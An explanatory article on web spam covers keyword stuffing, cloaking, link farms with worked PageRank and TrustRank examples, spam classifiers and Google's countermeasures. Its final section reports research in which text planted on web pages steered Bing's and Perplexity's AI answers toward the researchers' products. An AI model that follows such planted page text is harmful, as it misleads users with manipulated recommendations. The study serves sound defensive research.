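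Stuffed pages look strange to visitors, so spammers hid the extra words with the colour tricks they also used in email. They could also use cloaking, in which a web server sends one page to visitors and another to the search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages. The server recognises the crawler by its IP address or by the name it gives itself. A third method was to redirect visitors to another page as soon as the stuffed one loaded. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* noted that researchers had proposed many methods against stuffed text and links, but few had studied cloaking.

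Cloaking and redirection let a web spammer show the search engine any text he likes, because his customers never see it. An email spammer has less freedom, since his customers have to read the disguised text.

### How a link farm raises its target

PageRank, the best-known measure of importance, treats a link as a vote that counts for more if it comes from an important page. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the score of page p as

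r(p) = α × the sum of r(q)/ω(q) over all pages q that link to p + (1 − α)/N

Here ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. Every page receives a fixed score of (1 − α)/N and divides 85 percent of its own score equally among the pages it links to.

In a web of four pages, a spammer owns his target page and two others, and someone else owns the fourth, a blog. Each page gets a fixed score of 0.15/4 = 0.0375.

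| Links in place | Target's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0375 |
| The spammer's two other pages link to the target | 0.101 |
| The target also links back to both | 0.365 |
| The blog also links to the target | 0.480 |

Linking back helps because the score the target passes on returns to it, less the 15 percent lost at each step. The blog's link adds only 0.032 directly, but this circulation raises the link's total effect to 0.115.

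The spammer's three pages form a small link farm. Every other page links to the target, and the target links only to the spammer's own pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe this arrangement as one that gives the target the highest possible score. If n pages link to the target and the farm has no links from outside, the target scores (1 + 0.85n)/0.2775 times as high as a page that nobody links to. With 1,000 pages, it scores about 3,070 times as high. Farms had once been too expensive for most spammers, but falling prices for domains and hosting had made them common by 2005. In *The Classification Power of Web Features* (2014), Erdélyi, Benczúr and colleagues found one IP address that served 3,544 sites of a single farm.

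Spammers also wanted links from other people's pages. In comment spam, they posted links on blogs, message boards and guest books, often with a harmless remark such as "Nice story". They bought expired domains that other sites still linked to. They built "honey pots", useful pages such as copies of Unix documentation, to attract honest links. These pages secretly linked to the target page.

### TrustRank

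Gyöngyi and colleagues based their defence on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam. In TrustRank, people check a small set of seed sites by hand, and trust then spreads from the good ones along their links. The equation is the same as for PageRank, except that only the good seeds receive a fixed score, which is (1 − α)/k for each of k good seeds.

Suppose the blog in the four-page example is the only seed, with a trust of 0.15. As long as it doesn't link to the target, the whole farm has zero trust, however many pages the spammer adds. But if the target gets a link in the blog's comments, and the blog has no other links, the target's trust rises to 0.46, three times the blog's. With 99 other links on the blog, the target's trust would be only 0.0046, because the blog's trust is split among all 100 links. Sender reputation gives email providers a similar protection against volume,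 since a spammer can't earn a good record just by sending more mail.

The researchers tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. To find useful seeds, they ran PageRank with all links reversed, which favours sites whose links lead to many others. Many of the highest-ranked sites were spammers' copies of a web directory, so the researchers dropped sites that no major directory listed. They checked 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178, each run by an identifiable organisation such as a government office or a university.

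They then sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5 percent of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Spam made up almost 20 percent of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group and about half in the ninth and tenth. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average.

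TrustRank was much less effective at identifying spam lower in its ranking. Across its top ten groups, 86 percent of the sampled sites were good, only slightly more than the 82 percent in the whole sample. More than 13 million sites had no links from other sites, so they all received a trust score of zero, whether good or bad. One of the researchers judged every sampled site, after watching search company experts at work.

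The choice of seeds can also distort the scores. *Topical TrustRank* argued that a seed set may not represent all the topics on the web, and that trust favours larger communities of sites. A new site on an obscure subject may therefore rank low because no trusted site has linked to it yet. The paper proposed calculating trust separately for each topic.

### Recognising spam by its text

A search engine can also learn what spam pages look like. Ntoulas and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, labelled 17,168 English pages by hand and found that 2,364, or 13.8 percent, were spam. They measured properties that a program could calculate quickly from the page itself:

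- Pages with more than about 24 words in the title were more likely to be spam than not.
- Half of the pages with an average word length of eight letters were spam, partly because spammers ran words together, as in "freemp3", to match queries typed without spaces.
- Of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less when compressed, 70 percent were spam, because repeated text compresses well.
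- Pages with unusually few of the commonest English words were often spam, since a list of keywords contains little "the" or "of".

They also checked how likely each page's sequences of words were in ordinary English. Compressibility was the best single property, but it identified only 27.9 percent of the spam. Combining the properties in a decision tree, which classifies a page through a series of yes-or-no tests, worked much better. Bagging and boosting, two ways of combining the votes of ten trees, improved the results further.

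| Classifier | Spam caught | Legitimate pages misclassified, of 14,804 |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | 82.1% | 364 |
| Ten trees, bagging | 84.4% | 193 |
| Ten trees, boosting | 86.2% | 199 |

As email filters, the last two classifiers would block 1.3 percent of legitimate messages, which would be hard to accept. A search engine could use such a classifier more safely by lowering the rank of suspicious pages instead of removing them.

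The pages came from a crawl that had already discarded some spam, which may have made the task harder, but nobody had written them to get past this classifier. Ntoulas and colleagues warned that spammers could easily fool some of the tests, for example by adding common words to a list of keywords, and expected accuracy to decline. They thought a search engine could still succeed if it caught enough spam to make spamming more expensive than writing genuine content.

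### The AIRWeb challenges

The taxonomy appeared in 2005 at the *First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (AIRWeb), alongside papers on link farms and cloaking. The 2006 workshop included a paper on Anti-Trust Rank, which reverses TrustRank by starting from known spam pages and spreading distrust back to the pages that link to them.

Researchers needed shared collections for web spam, as they did for email. *A reference collection for web spam* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) presented WEBSPAM-UK2006, the first public collection with pages, links, and labels from a large, varied group of judges. Its successor covers 105,896,555 pages on 114,529 hosts (roughly, websites) in the .uk domain, according to the Laboratory of Web Algorithmics' *Web Spam Collections*.

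Filters designed for email also did well on web pages. *Content-based Web Spam Detection* (Cormack, 2007) describes an entry to the 2007 challenge that combined ten classifiers built from two email filters, a compression-based filter and OSBF-Lua, the leading filter of TREC 2006. The most accurate classifier used only the names of the hosts that linked to a site. In Cormack's tests on the labelled data, the combined system had an area under the ROC curve of 0.980, which means it put about 2 percent of pairs of spam and legitimate hosts in the wrong order. Erdélyi and colleagues list text compression and a version of the support vector machine as the best performers in the earlier challenges.

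The 2008 challenge was harder. Only about 5 percent of the labelled hosts were spam, compared with 20 percent in the older collection, and the best entry scored 0.85. Erdélyi and colleagues later raised this to 0.90. They reached 0.893 using a sample of each site's pages and no link information, so links added very little to their result. That doesn't contradict Cormack's finding, since he used a different collection and treated the names of linking hosts as text.

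Even a score of 0.90 means that 10 percent of pairs were in the wrong order, a much higher error rate than that of the best email filters at TREC. But the web classifiers had only 4,000 labelled hosts to learn from and received no later corrections.

### Differences from email

Search engines have an advantage over email providers, which see only the mail sent to their own users. A search engine collects links from across the web, and a spammer can't hide the links that raise his page's ranking, because they count only if the crawler finds them.

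The web spammer has an advantage too, because search results are public. He can check his rank with a single search, whereas an email spammer needs test accounts to find out where his messages went. The search engine can't hide this feedback and still be useful. But the feedback is slow, because after changing a page the spammer has to wait for the crawler to return. His rank may also change because other people changed their pages.

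Ranking also makes spammers compete with one another, because only one page can be first for a query, whereas many spam messages can reach the same inbox. Each spammer therefore has a reason to build a larger farm than his rivals, even if the search engine changes nothing.

### Google's countermeasures

In January 2005 Google introduced the nofollow attribute, a mark added to a link's HTML so that search engines don't count the link towards the target's rank. Yahoo and MSN supported it, and makers of blog software began adding it to links in comments. In the four-page example, the attribute would lower the target's score from 0.480 back to 0.365. Comment spam continued anyway, because posting a comment cost spammers almost nothing, some sites didn't use the mark, and readers could still click the links.

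Google made two larger changes to its rankings in the following decade. Panda, in February 2011, lowered the rankings of sites with thin or copied content, and Google said it noticeably affected 11.8 percent of American queries. Penguin, in April 2012, targeted keyword stuffing and artificial links, and affected about 3.1 percent of English queries. Neither figure measures how much spam the changes removed.

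Penguin also created the worry that someone could lower a competitor's rank by pointing spam links at the competitor's site, much as a company could poison a customer's email filter against a rival's bid. Later in 2012, Google gave site owners a way to disown links. In 2016, it changed Penguin to discount spam links instead of demoting the whole site, which removed most of the reason for such an attack.

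Language models made it easy to produce original-looking text in bulk. In March 2024 Google prohibited "scaled content abuse", the production of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. The rule applies whether people or programs write the pages, so Google doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote them. Google also prohibited the misuse of expired domains, which the 2005 taxonomy had already described. It later claimed that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45 percent, but outsiders can't check that figure.

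### Pages written for AI answers

Some search services now use a language model to write an answer from the pages they retrieve. Sellers with web pages then want the model to mention their products, and a high rank is only one way to achieve this. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr put text meant to influence the model on web pages, and got Bing's and Perplexity's search services to favour their products over competitors'. They also found that every seller has a reason to do this, although the answers become worse for everyone when all sellers do it.

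Milder rewriting seems to work less well. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested methods of rewording a page so that a model would give it more prominence. Most had little effect, and some made the page less prominent. Moving the page higher in the list of sources given to the model helped much more, and the gains from rewording shrank as more sellers adopted it. Spammers who want to influence an AI answer therefore still have good reason to attack the ordinary search ranking that determines which pages the model receives.
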